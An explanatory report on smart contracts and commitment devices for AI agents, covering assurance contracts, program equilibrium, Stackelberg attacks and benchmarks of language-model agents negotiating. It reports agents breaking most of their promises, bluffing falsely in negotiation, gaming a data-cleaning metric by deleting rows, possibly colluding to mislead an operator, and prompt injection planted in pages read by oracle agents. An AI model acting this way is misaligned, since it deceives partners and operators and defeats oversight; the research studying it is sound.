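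The agents have to believe that the bonus will be paid, and a smart contract can help with this. The entrepreneur could owe at most nine bonuses and can lock the 9 needed to pay them in the contract beforehand. *A Smarter Kickstarter (with Alex Tabarrok)* also suggests that a blockchain would reduce the trust that strangers need.

The bonus keeps pessimism from reinforcing itself, because an agent that expects failure now wants to pledge and collect the bonus. It doesn't stop free-riding among twelve agents, since one that is sure of success still prefers to stay out and get 8.

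More seriously, the entrepreneur rarely knows what the project is worth to each agent. Tabarrok considers a case where each agent's private value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best contract for a large group then requires pledges from about half its members and succeeds about half the time. He writes that expected profit grows in proportion to the size of the group, but his formula gives slower growth. Leaving aside the project's cost, the formula gives a profit of about 2 for a group of 100 and about 20 for a group of 10,000, although the project is worth on average 50 to the first group and 5,000 to the second. The profit comes entirely from the chance that exactly the required number of agents pledge, which makes each pledge decisive, and this chance shrinks as the group grows.

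The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* also expresses doubt that these contracts can raise much money where it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some floor. It suggests that artificial general intelligence might do better, because it could better predict what other agents want and because anyone could read the agents' code. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports that refund bonuses worked in laboratory experiments by Tabarrok, Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. This is the assessment of Tabarrok, who invented the contracts, but it rests on experiments as well as theory.

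### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a way to get cooperation without deposits or bonuses. Each player submits a program that makes the player's choice, and each program receives the other's text as input. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both agents submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, and A gets at most 1. Neither agent gains by switching, even if the two never meet again. The earlier "I contribute if and only if you do" contracts use the same idea. Cooperation isn't guaranteed here either, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

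Comparing texts is a crude test, because an extra space in one program would make the two defect on each other even though they behave identically. Comparing behaviour would avoid this, but by Rice's theorem no general procedure can work out what every possible program will do. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that a contract can still check whether the other party deployed one exact text. Agents that want to cooperate this way therefore need to agree on a text beforehand, perhaps a published standard.

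A second weakness is that an owner may be able to tamper with a program's inputs. Sun and colleagues imagine two cars at a crossroads, each able to inspect the other's program. A shared signal directs one car to proceed with caution and the other to stop. The first car's owner could gain by altering it to misread the signal as permission to drive fast, perhaps without changing the program that the other car inspected. The data-cleaning agents have a similar problem with outputs. A's program may issue the command to clean, but a separate tool has to carry it out. Program equilibrium is most secure when the program itself performs the promised action, such as sending tokens.

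### Why one-sided offers fall short

So far we have assumed that the agents already have a suitable contract. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, ask which contracts self-interested players would choose to write. In their model, players can make binding offers before a game begins, such as "if you do this, I will pay you that". The offers cost nothing to make, and everyone knows all the payoffs.

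Their main example is a public good, but the same reasoning applies to the data set. Suppose A and B each promise to pay the other 2 for cleaning. If both clean, the payments cancel out and each keeps 3. If only B cleans, A gets 5 but owes B 2, so A still ends with 3. If B doesn't clean, A gets 2 by cleaning and 1 by not cleaning. Cleaning is therefore never the worse choice, and a slightly higher payment would make it strictly better.

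But each agent can gain by changing its half of this pair of offers. Once B has promised to pay, for example, A can promise to return whatever B pays it and offer B only 1.1 for cleaning. A then has no reason to clean, so it doesn't. B gets 1.1 by cleaning and 1 by doing nothing, so it cleans its half. A ends with 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 instead of 3. Half the data set stays dirty, and the two agents together get 5 instead of 6.

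B can make the same calculation. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with two players, a definite set of offers can support an outcome only if each player gets at least what it could secure if it alone made offers. In this game, that is about 4 each, so the agents would need about 8 in total, but the most they can get is 6. Even though every promise is binding, no stable pair of offers leads both to clean.

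This result applies when the players make their offers separately and at the same time. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that letting two players make offers in turn supports more efficient outcomes of a certain type. Jackson and Wilkie expect other institutions to appear where voluntary offers fail, such as limits on the contracts people may write, agents who hold bonds, and adjudication that binds both sides. A deposit contract that binds both agents or neither is one such institution. It stops A from profiting from B's promise while undoing its own. But it works only if both agents treat it as the contract to sign, and A may prefer to publish a less equal one.

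### The advantage of committing first

The contracts that let agents promise to cooperate also let them make threats. In *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021), players can deploy contracts that rule out some of their own moves before a game begins. A single contract reproduces the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a plan before its rival responds. With two contracts, the leader can make its contract depend on the text of the rival's, and so punish the rival for choosing the wrong contract. Deploying first never puts a player at a disadvantage, because it can deploy an empty contract that commits it to nothing.

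Landis and Schwartzbach call the hostile use of this power a Stackelberg attack. In their simplest example, one player has a coin and can keep it or give it to a second player, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without a contract, the first player keeps the coin, because the second would never carry out a threat that destroys both. If the second player has irrevocably committed by contract to trigger annihilation unless it receives the coin, the first player hands it over.

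The data-cleaning agents can do this without a weapon. Suppose they share twenty data sets, and A publishes an irrevocable contract. If B commits to cleaning its half of all twenty, A will clean its half of seven. Otherwise A will clean nothing. B gets 7 × 3 = 21 by accepting and 20 by refusing, so it accepts. A gets 21 from the seven shared jobs and 13 × 5 = 65 from the other thirteen, for a total of 86. Full cooperation would have given each agent 60.

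If B had published first, the figures would be reversed. If both publish such demands without seeing the other's, neither demand is met and each gets 20. The same race to commit first can spoil an assurance contract. When ten of twelve agents must pledge, the first two to bind themselves never to pledge leave the project dependent on all ten others. Those ten get 3 each, and the two holdouts get 8 each. If a third agent also binds itself never to pledge, the project fails for everyone.

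Agents have some protection against such threats. A's threat works only if B sees it before committing to anything and believes that neither A nor A's operator can take it back. For work done off-chain, B would probably believe the threat only if a large deposit backed it. An agent with many partners may also do well to refuse unequal terms as a rule, since giving in once invites further demands. Whether a counter-threat works depends on timing. Landis and Schwartzbach construct a three-player game in which one player can disarm another's threat by committing before that player does, but not by committing last.

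They also show that an attack can break an escrow that looked safe. Both sides lock deposits, and if the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract checks the digital item by its hash. Suppose the item is worth 30 to the buyer, the price is 20 and the buyer's deposit is 5. The seller commits to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. The buyer then raises a false dispute and loses the deposit, but still comes out 5 ahead instead of getting nothing. The seller gains nothing, so the attack depends on the assumption that a player with nothing to lose will choose to hurt the other. The escrow with the fallible oracle resists the attack, partly because a seller who provokes a false dispute might lose it through the oracle's error.

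Attackers can profit more clearly from an auction, as Landis and Schwartzbach show in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023). Suppose two identical items are for sale and three buyers value them at 10, 14 and 16. Normally the two higher bidders pay just over 10 each and gain about 4 and 6, while the third buyer gets nothing. Suppose instead that the buyer with the highest value commits to bidding almost nothing if the others commit to bidding even less, and to bidding just over 10 if they refuse. If they agree, that buyer gets one item nearly free, and the other two enter a lottery for the second item, worth 5 and 7 to them on average. Both gain more than they would by refusing. The seller gets almost nothing instead of about 20.

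These buyers colluded without negotiating or trusting one another, because one of them published a contract and the others responded to it. But if the lowest buyer valued the item at 5, the middle one would gain 9 in the ordinary auction and refuse the lottery. The buyers also need to know roughly how much the others value the item, which is easier on a blockchain, where pending transactions are public. Landis and Schwartzbach show that the auctions blockchains use to sell space in the next block are vulnerable to this attack in theory. They suggest that the attack may help predict how advanced AI systems with internet access would behave.

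Agents could find such attacks more easily in small games than in large ones. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for games with two contracts in which every player can see all earlier moves. In general, finding the best contract is computationally infeasible, which hampers attackers but also prevents designers from routinely proving a large system safe. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) argues that the usual safety analysis misses the problem altogether because it ignores the other contracts that a contract's users can deploy.

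### The case for decentralised commitment devices

Sun and colleagues accept many of these dangers but still favour blockchains as commitment devices for AI agents. They argue that law and regulation are too slow for games between fast programs, particularly programs that have never interacted. Researchers studying cooperative AI often assume a trusted mediator that sees every agent's plans and enforces agreements. A real mediator could take bribes, collude with one side or favour itself, and Sun and colleagues cite the US government's antitrust case over Google's advertising auctions as a warning. Smart contracts and cryptography would reduce the need to trust any single party. They would also let researchers test cooperation with real money at stake, since programs on blockchains already compete for sums from millions to billions of dollars.

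Sun and colleagues work mostly for organisations with an interest in blockchains, including Flashbots, the Ethereum Foundation and the investment firm Pantera Capital. They are nonetheless frank about the weaknesses:

- Agents may have to reveal code, model parameters or plans that they or their operators want to keep private. Technology that hides these things slows the agents down and limits the contracts they can write.
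- A partner needs assurance that an agent really runs the program it claims to run. Cryptographic proofs can provide this, but at the time they made a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, ten to twenty times slower to run. Most systems therefore relied on monitoring and penalties.
- Agents may misreport what they saw or did, or appear under many identities.
- Agents may block one another's messages, so that a rival's commitment never arrives.
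- Whoever proposes the contract can keep nearly all the gains. In earlier experiments with learning agents, some learned to propose terms that left the others almost nothing.

A smart contract still needs a mediator, because a block producer has to decide which transactions enter the next block and in what order. The producer can see pending transactions and profit by placing its own just before or after them, a practice known as maximal extractable value (MEV). Sun and colleagues regard this as equivalent to a mediator exploiting the agents it serves.

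Control over the order of transactions is especially valuable to agents racing to commit. In the example with twenty data sets, the agent whose contract comes first gets 86 and the other gets 21, so each would pay up to 65 to be first. If a block producer sold first place to the higher bidder and the bidding reached that limit, the block producer would collect 65 and each agent would be left with 21, only 1 more than if neither had cleaned anything.

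## Do AI agents cooperate better when they can sign contracts?

Usually they do, at least in games, but how much contracts help depends heavily on the model, the game and the form of the contract. The theory so far has assumed that players recognise a good contract and act on it. An AI agent might instead propose useless terms, refuse good ones, or sign and then play badly. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens.

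### Learning agents that pay each other

Some early tests used agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts toward those that earn more reward. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studied games such as Cleanup, where agents earn reward by eating apples that grow only if a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so selfish agents all go after the apples and the river stays dirty.

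A contract in this study moves reward from one agent to another according to what they do. One agent proposes it, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. For example, an apple eater can offer to pay another agent for each polluted square it cleans. After signing, agents can still act as they like, but the payments change which actions earn them the most reward.

In the data-cleaning example, such a contract could fine an agent 2.5 for leaving its half dirty and give the money to a partner that cleaned. If only one agent cleans, both then end up with 2.5. Each agent is now better off cleaning whatever its partner does, since it gets 3 instead of 2.5 if the partner cleans and 2.5 instead of 1 if the partner doesn't. Both agents also have a reason to sign, because without the contract they would get 1 each.

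Christoffersen and colleagues prove far more generally that agents that always act in their own interest will reach the highest total reward the game allows. The proof assumes that every agent can observe the whole game and that contracts can attach large enough payments to any action in any situation. Jackson and Wilkie's negative result doesn't apply here, because a single proposal binds everyone or nobody.

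The proof also supports Sun and colleagues' warning about unequal terms, because the other agents will accept as little as they would get without a contract. In the data-cleaning game, the proposer would get 5 of the 6 points and its partner 1.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games. They report that their contract training method roughly matched or outperformed a single controller running all the agents in complex games such as Cleanup. But the agents needed up to ten million training steps in each game. Language models can read a contract they have never seen and write new ones. *CoopEval*, which makes a much larger comparison of its own, lists two early tests of this, by Yocum and colleagues in 2023 and Yan and colleagues in 2024.

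### CoopEval's comparison of four mechanisms

CoopEval tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the weaker GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Each model was told to maximize its own points and played against every other model as well as copies of itself. There were four main games:

- The prisoner's dilemma, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection.
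- The traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. The cheaper seller gains 2 points and the dearer one loses 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
- A public goods game, in which three players decide whether to pay into a pot. The pot grows by half and is shared equally, even with those who paid nothing.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

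With no mechanism to encourage cooperation, the newer models nearly always defected. CoopEval then added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, partners changed every round, and agents saw a record of their new partner's past play. A fuller version of the record also covered the past play of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation, agents could hand their decision to a mediator that followed a published plan, such as "cooperate if both players delegate, otherwise defect".

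Contracts worked in four steps:

1. Every agent proposed a payment for each possible action. A positive number meant that a player choosing the action would receive points from the others, and a negative number that it would pay them.
2. The agents voted for as many of the proposals as they liked. The one with the most votes won, and chance decided ties.
3. Each agent chose whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if all of them signed.
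4. The agents played, and the program added or subtracted the payments.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract could award 1 point for cooperating and deduct 1 for defecting. If both players do the same thing, the transfers cancel out. If only one cooperates, it ends up with 2 points and the defector with 1, so defecting is no longer the better choice.

The table below rescales CoopEval's average scores so that 0 is what the players would earn if all defected and 100 is what they would earn if all cooperated.

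| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 2 | 10 | 43 | 23 |
| Reputation, simple record | 41 | 4 | 17 | 67 | 32 |
| Repetition | 77 | 36 | 33 | 89 | 59 |
| Mediation | 83 | 67 | 47 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 71 | 88 | 78 | 80 |

Contracts had the highest average score, mostly because of the public goods game, where they scored 88 and no other mechanism reached 50. In that game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agents did. One good proposal was often enough, since the agents could vote for it and ignore the rest. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B were also better at playing under a signed contract than at deciding whether to delegate to a mediator.

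In the trust game, contracts worked less well than both repetition and mediation. For most models, only 50 to 67 percent of proposed contracts made cooperation stable, compared with 83 percent for Claude. The two players have different roles, but a contract had to attach the same payment to an action no matter which player took it, which may have made good terms harder to find.

Contracts also did poorly in the stag hunt, an extra game in which a player does best by cooperating if they expect the other to cooperate. Contracts raised the average score from 3.7 to 4.3 out of 5, while every other mechanism raised it to at least 4.7. CoopEval suggests that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. Players in this game only need to be confident that their partner will cooperate, and negotiating payments gives weaker models more chances to make a mistake.

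A contract can leave a signer worse off. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, compared with 1.04 without them. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 with contracts, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation pays, so it gained partly at other players' expense. Both models' averages varied widely between repetitions. CoopEval calls Claude "overly nice" in some contract games and predicts that the problem will fade when partners defect less often.

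CoopEval simulated what would happen if users moved to better-performing models, so that successful models spread and unsuccessful ones dwindled. The average score fell to 2 with no mechanism and rose to 99 or more with repetition, mediation or contracts. Contracts therefore had a clear advantage over repetition only while weaker models were present. Agents that expect to meet again may not need a contract once their partners are competent.

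Strangers who can't sign a contract usually rely on reputation, and its low scores are more surprising. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Extra information made the results worse, perhaps because the record was a long, nested list of past games. A simple rating might work better, but CoopEval didn't test one.

### Agreements in code and in plain language

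CoopEval's contracts were lists of numbers. Wyse and colleagues instead let agents bargain in conversation, and compared agreements turned into code with agreements left in ordinary language. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, is a game for two players, Red and Blue, on a four-by-four board. Both start in the same corner and try to reach the opposite one. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. Each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour and two green ones. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for every chip it has left, or nothing if it doesn't get there.

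On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can finish alone. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, only Blue needs help, which puts Red in a stronger bargaining position.

In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but they can refuse when the time comes. Six models played against copies of themselves, with instructions to care only about their own score, and broke 32 percent of these promises on average.

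A contract adds an agreement that the players negotiate before the first move, in at most eight turns. Wyse and colleagues tried three forms:

- In a coded trading contract, another language model, acting as judge, turns the conversation into a list of squares and the player who pays for each. Both players must approve the list. The program then makes the payments automatically.
- In a plain-language contract, the conversation itself is the agreement. The judge rereads it at every move and decides whether it covers that move.
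- In a points contract, the players agree how many of their 20 finishing points they will hand over if they reach the goal.

With coded trading contracts, both players reached the goal in 79 percent of games, up from 60 percent with no contract. Points contracts made little difference, at 62 percent, and plain-language contracts did slightly worse than none, at 57 percent. Results varied widely between models, as the next table shows for coded trading contracts.

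| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Both finish, no contract | Both finish, coded contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 44% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 26% | 68% |

Three models gained a great deal from contracts, while the others hardly gained at all. Broken promises explain only part of this difference, since Llama Scout broke more than half of its promises and gained nothing. Most models played each board only once with each type of contract, so small differences in the table mean little.

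The gain was much smaller in another version of the game, where players swapped chips on the spot. With coded contracts, both players finished in 71 percent of games, up from 65 percent, and their combined score rose from 81 to 84 percent of the maximum. An immediate swap leaves little to enforce. Contracts helped more when one player had to perform before the other, which is also when people usually want them.

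The plain-language contracts seem to have failed because the agents relied on them too much. The judge was not the cause. Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, although this count leaves out any moves it wrongly refused. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both forms of trading contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to arrange further help. They made 1.4 further proposals per game with a plain-language contract and 3.0 with a coded one. When they declined to trade, they nearly always gave the existing contract as the reason, even though it was not enough to get them to the goal.

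### How two copies of GPT-4.1 reached a deal

Wyse and colleagues reproduce one negotiation from a board where neither player could finish alone. Red first offered to pay for two of Blue's moves if Blue paid for two of Red's. Blue pointed out that one of the squares in the offer was blue, so a red chip would be useless there. Blue also claimed that it could reach the goal by a longer route without help.

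That claim was false, whether Blue was bluffing or had misread the board. Red accepted it anyway and improved its offer, now asking for three blue chips and promising two red chips and a green one. Blue checked the new terms square by square and found another mistake. Red had offered a red chip for the green goal square and nothing for a red square that Blue had to cross to get there.

Blue proposed a corrected list that assigned three of Blue's own chips to Red's route, and two red chips and a green one to Blue's route. Both agents agreed to it. If they then followed the routes they had described, each would spend six chips and finish with 70 points, giving them the best possible combined result.

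The deal was good, but the agents nearly signed a faulty contract that would have left Blue stranded. A program would have carried out that version as reliably as the correct one.

Other deals were less equal. On a board where only Blue needed help, Red asked for all 20 of Blue's finishing points in return for a single red chip and settled for 18. Red did better in such talks when it knew how much Blue depended on it. In tests with GPT-4.1, Red gained an average of 12.9 points net when each player could see the other's position and chips, but only 5.1 when neither could. Agents that negotiate on a public blockchain risk the same disadvantage as Blue, because a counterparty can look up their balances.

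### Reliable and unreliable partners

Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the boards where each player needed the other. GPT-4.1 usually kept its promises to Qwen3-30B when Qwen3-30B moved first, but Qwen3-30B kept only 6 of its 102 promises in return. GPT-4.1 averaged 3 points in these games, and Qwen3-30B averaged 52. With a coded contract, both models' averages rose, to 49 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for Qwen3-30B.

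Claude Haiku 4.5 kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1. Their combined score was about 130 out of a possible 140 without a contract, and about 120 with a coded one. When partners already keep their promises, a contract may add negotiation and rigid terms without solving any problem. An agent would therefore benefit from checking whether its partner keeps promises before insisting on a contract.

### Groups that write their own laws

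A contract that every member must sign is harder to use in a large group, because one member can block it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents make binding rules by majority vote. Five agents share a fishery for up to twelve rounds. The remaining fish double after each round, up to the lake's capacity, and each agent needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out for good.

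In an arrangement that resembles a small DAO, the agents can write laws as short Python programs that set catch limits, impose fines, move money into and out of a common treasury, or expel a member. Software tests each proposed law before the vote and runs the approved laws in every later round.

When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 percent with laws. This result is only suggestive, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When fish were scarce, laws hardly helped. In the harshest setting, where the lake could not feed all five agents, the share rose only from 0 to 2.5 percent.

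Binding rules did little for groups that had nothing to distribute, and money made more difference. When Rehm started the treasury with 100 units in the harshest setting, 27.5 percent of groups succeeded, nearly all by sharing out the money and keeping all five members. The agents still had to pass a law to use the money.

Without such a reserve, a group could save itself by expelling someone early. Agents often proposed this but rarely approved it. Proposals passed only 1.6 percent of the time when the test results showed who would be expelled. Rehm then put versions of one law to repeated votes. When the test showed who would be expelled immediately, 8 percent of votes were in favour, compared with 55 percent when the expulsion would come only in a later crisis and the test therefore showed nobody leaving.

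Showing voters the full source code did not close this gap, even though most of them described the expulsion in their own words. These agents could read a harmful clause and still vote for it, although supporters of smart contracts often see public code as a protection.

### Enforcement that costs nothing

In all of these experiments, enforcement works almost perfectly and costs the agents nothing. Christoffersen and colleagues write the payments directly into the agents' rewards, so the agents cannot break a contract. CoopEval's program has direct access to each player's action and moves the points without a fee. Its agents don't have to lock up any money first, so they can promise payments they could not otherwise afford.

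CT-Bench sets an agent's score for the whole game to zero if it can't deliver a promised chip, while a smart contract can take only what the agent has deposited. Rehm's laws control the fishery itself, so they can limit the catch directly. A smart contract could fine a fishing company but couldn't keep its boats in harbour. If the referee makes mistakes, agents would need larger deposits and would keep less of the gain, as the deposit formula showed. None of the experiments measures how quickly the benefits would disappear.

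It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from enforcement and how much from talking. In CT-Bench, only the agents with contracts negotiated. Talking alone probably doesn't explain the result, since plain-language contracts involved the same kind of negotiation and did worse. But the fairest test would let agents negotiate an agreement that nobody enforces, and neither CT-Bench nor CoopEval includes that test. Rehm's agents could talk whether or not they could make laws, so that comparison better isolates the effect of binding rules, but it also provides the weakest evidence of a benefit.

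None of these experiments used a blockchain, real or simulated. There seems to be no published experiment from 2026 in which language-model agents used one to make binding agreements with each other, though the field is growing fast and one may exist. Such a test would have to include transaction fees, delays, incorrect data from oracles, and rivals who see a contract before it takes effect.

### Nobody outside the game

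The experiments also don't show whether agents would use contracts to collude. In CoopEval and CT-Bench, everyone affected by a contract is a player who can refuse to sign it. CoopEval warns that its methods could help agents collude to harm others, but it doesn't test this. Wyse and colleagues leave collusion to future work with more than two players. Price-fixing experiments do include outsiders, the customers, but they don't test whether agents would use contracts to fix prices.

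Rehm's expulsion votes come closest, because a majority can sacrifice a member without its consent. The agents were reluctant to sacrifice a member whose name they could see. But this reluctance may not be stable, since changing one sentence in the instructions raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. The victims were also members of the group, not customers or operators.

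CoopEval hid the names of the games and labelled the actions only with codes such as A0 and A1, so the models that wrote good contracts could not tell whether "A0" meant cleaning a shared data set or keeping prices high. A model that knew what the action was and whom it would harm might refuse to write the contract, but these experiments did not test that.

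## What can a smart contract check, and what lies out of its reach?

When researchers had AI agents play games, the program that enforced an agreement had a complete record of every move. A smart contract on a blockchain has only the ledger's records and whatever data somebody sends it, so how much it can enforce depends on what the agents promise.

### From payments to secrets

| Promise | Evidence a contract can use | How well a program can check it |
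|---|---|---|
| Pay 20 USDC by Friday | The ledger itself | Fully |
| Publish a price list or deliver a signed file | A hash, a signature or an oracle's report | Well, if the source is reliable |
| Repair a machine or spend a month on research | Photographs, sensor readings, an evaluator's opinion | Poorly |
| Keep a secret, do a hidden favour or refrain from something | Usually none | Hardly at all |

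A contract can easily check on-chain payments because the ledger shows whether the money has arrived. It can also prevent an action that can only be taken through the contract. For example, the common fund described earlier never releases more than 50 USDC a week, and no member can override that limit.

Files are harder to check. A contract can compare a delivered file with a hash, but a buyer who doesn't have the file yet usually doesn't know its hash. A signature shows that the holder of a certain private key approved an exact text. That is enough to accept a daily reading from a weather office, but it doesn't show whether a translation is good. The cleaning of a shared data set is even harder to check. A program can count duplicate rows and empty fields, but an agent paid to reduce that count could delete the faulty rows instead of correcting them.

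An honest research team may find nothing after a month of work, and its report may look the same as one from a team that did nothing. Agents can avoid part of this problem by paying for results instead of effort. For instance, a program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but most research has no such test.

Promises of secrecy and restraint are the hardest to check. Suppose A receives B's data and promises never to train a model on them. A could break that promise on its own machines, and the breach might leave no trace. If only one breach in fifty is detected, the deposit formula requires a deposit of 100 to deter a gain of 2, even if the contract never punishes an innocent agent.

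Much collusion has the same difficulty. *The Ring of Gyges* (Juels, Kosba and Shi, 2016), a study of criminal smart contracts, points out that a contract can pay for an act only if a program can verify the act automatically. This limit applies to any secret bargain. Two agents that agreed to mislead an operator would need to send the contract evidence that they had done so, and the operator might see that evidence too.

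Of the three uses described at the start, the common fund depends least on outside information, since the contract can count votes and limit payments by itself. But it can't check whether the members spend the money well. An assurance contract can guarantee that everybody pays or nobody does, but not that the project gets built. Trades span the whole table, from token swaps, which a contract can carry out with no outside help, to the sale of a translation, which depends on an evaluator.

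### The oracle problem

An oracle confirms only where a report came from, so two agents that insure each other against rain in New York have to trust the weather website named in their contract. According to Allen and colleagues, a trustworthy source is often a good substitute for proof. That is reasonable for a weather service with no stake in the payout, but less so when the contract gives somebody a reason to influence the source.

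Using several reporters helps only to a degree. If five services each lock a deposit of 100 USDC and the contract accepts any answer that three of them give, someone who stands to gain more than 300 USDC from a false answer can afford to bribe three of them by covering their lost deposits. Reporters who also risk losing future income would want a larger bribe, but a contract holding 10,000 USDC would still tempt an attacker.

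The reporters' mistakes also need to be independent. If each of the five independently errs one time in ten, a majority is wrong less than one time in a hundred. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, lists a proposed standard, ERC-8033, for a council of agents that acts as an oracle. The agents lock deposits and submit sealed answers before revealing them, so none can copy another's answer. But if all five run the same model and read the same web page, they may all make the same mistakes, and the majority would then be wrong one time in ten. Whoever wrote the page could also plant instructions for the agents in it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) lists this attack, known as prompt injection, among the threats to agents that make transactions.

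Such failures have already cost a lot of money. Xia and colleagues cite a loss of 1.78 million dollars at the lending service Moonwell after somebody misconfigured an oracle. Bridges, which move tokens between blockchains, also rely on outside reports, because neither blockchain has direct access to the other's records. According to Xakep's *DeFi-проекты потеряли $1,3 млрд из-за взломов в 2026 году* (2026), a Russian report on thefts from financial services built on smart contracts, attackers took about 290 million dollars from KelpDAO's bridge in April 2026 after its verification system confirmed a false message. The usual remedy is to require several independent verifiers, but about 47 percent of the applications built on LayerZero, the messaging system the bridge used, still rely on only one.

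### Proving which program is running

An agent may also want to know which program is behind a partner's address. Allen and colleagues note that organisations sometimes claim to run one program while others suspect them of running another. The three main ways to check differ in cost and in whom the partner has to trust.

When a program starts in a trusted execution environment, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key certified by the manufacturer. A partner can compare this hash with that of the published program. The hardware also encrypts the program's data, so the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 10 percent for most language-model queries run this way. Nearly half of all Ethereum blocks already come from systems that use trusted computing,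 according to Allen and colleagues.

Its weakness is physical access to the server. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that somebody with this access could use equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, sometimes including the keys that sign the certificates. Operators have this access to their own machines, and may be the people a partner distrusts. The partner could insist on a machine in a large cloud company's data centre, but would then have to trust the cloud company.

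A zero-knowledge proof can show, without a special chip, that a given output came from a given input and a model with a given hash. The operator runs the model and computes a short proof, which a contract can check while the model stays secret. Producing the proof is slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, while a modern graphics chip normally takes about a second to run the pass itself. Some proof systems also depend on a secret number from their initial setup, and anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs.

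Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, had a blockchain check proofs from an agent at every step. The agent was a tiny neural network with 416 weights, all computed from its private key. A test version of the Solana blockchain stored a hash of the weights and accepted each step only with a proof that the network still used those weights. The agent ran for 2.36 days, and in a separate test the blockchain rejected a substituted network. Size is one obstacle to using this method with a language model, since a 13-billion-parameter model has about 30 million times as many weights. Another is that a language model gets its weights from training, while weights computed from a key are in effect random numbers.

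Re-execution with challenges is cheaper because nobody has to produce a proof unless there is a dispute. It works as follows:

1. The operator publishes a result and locks a deposit.
2. For a set period, anybody may repeat the computation and object to the result.
3. If somebody objects, the two sides repeatedly halve the disputed computation until they disagree about a single step. For a computation of a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds.
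4. The contract carries out that step itself, and the side that was wrong loses its deposit.

If nobody disputes the result, the operator pays for one ordinary run and then waits for the objection period to end. In large Ethereum systems that process transactions this way, that period is usually about a week, which is too long for two agents trading a translation.

The method also needs someone to do the checking. If operators never cheat, checkers find nothing and earn nothing, so they may stop, which would make cheating safe. Checkers also need the model and its inputs, so neither can remain secret. Algithami points out that a language model's answers can vary between runs on the same input. An honest operator could therefore lose its deposit because a checker got a different answer. To prevent this, the parties have to fix every random choice and rounding rule in advance. Suzuki's network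 used whole-number arithmetic to give exactly the same result on different machines.

### A known program can still surprise its partner

Suppose one of these methods works perfectly and proves to B exactly which model A runs. If A were a short program that contributes if and only if B does, B could read the program and rely on it. B can't do this with a large model. According to Xia and colleagues, formal methods can verify that a bot with fixed rules meets its specification, but current proof systems cannot do the same for a 13-billion-parameter language model. The proof in *zkLLM* shows only that the model produced a certain answer, and that answer could still be to break a promise.

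A language model's behavior also depends on what it reads. In Rehm's fishery experiment, changing one sentence in the instructions reversed how most agents voted on their own removal. A certificate for the model alone would have been the same in both cases. A certificate could also cover the instructions, but not the messages, web pages and tool results the agent receives after signing.

B could test A's model beforehand. If the model kept its promise in all of 1,000 independent trials, B could be about 95 percent confident that it would break fewer than 0.3 percent of such promises. This estimate applies only to situations like those in the test, so trials with 20 dollars at stake might not predict how the model would act with 20,000 dollars at stake.

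A more reliable approach is to put a small program between the model and the money. A's wallet could be a contract that pays only five named suppliers and never more than 50 USDC a day. B could then read those rules instead of trying to predict what the model will do, since the wallet would reject any payment that breaks them. This works for anything that has to pass through the ledger, but not for what A does elsewhere, such as revealing B's data.

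### Who is behind an address?

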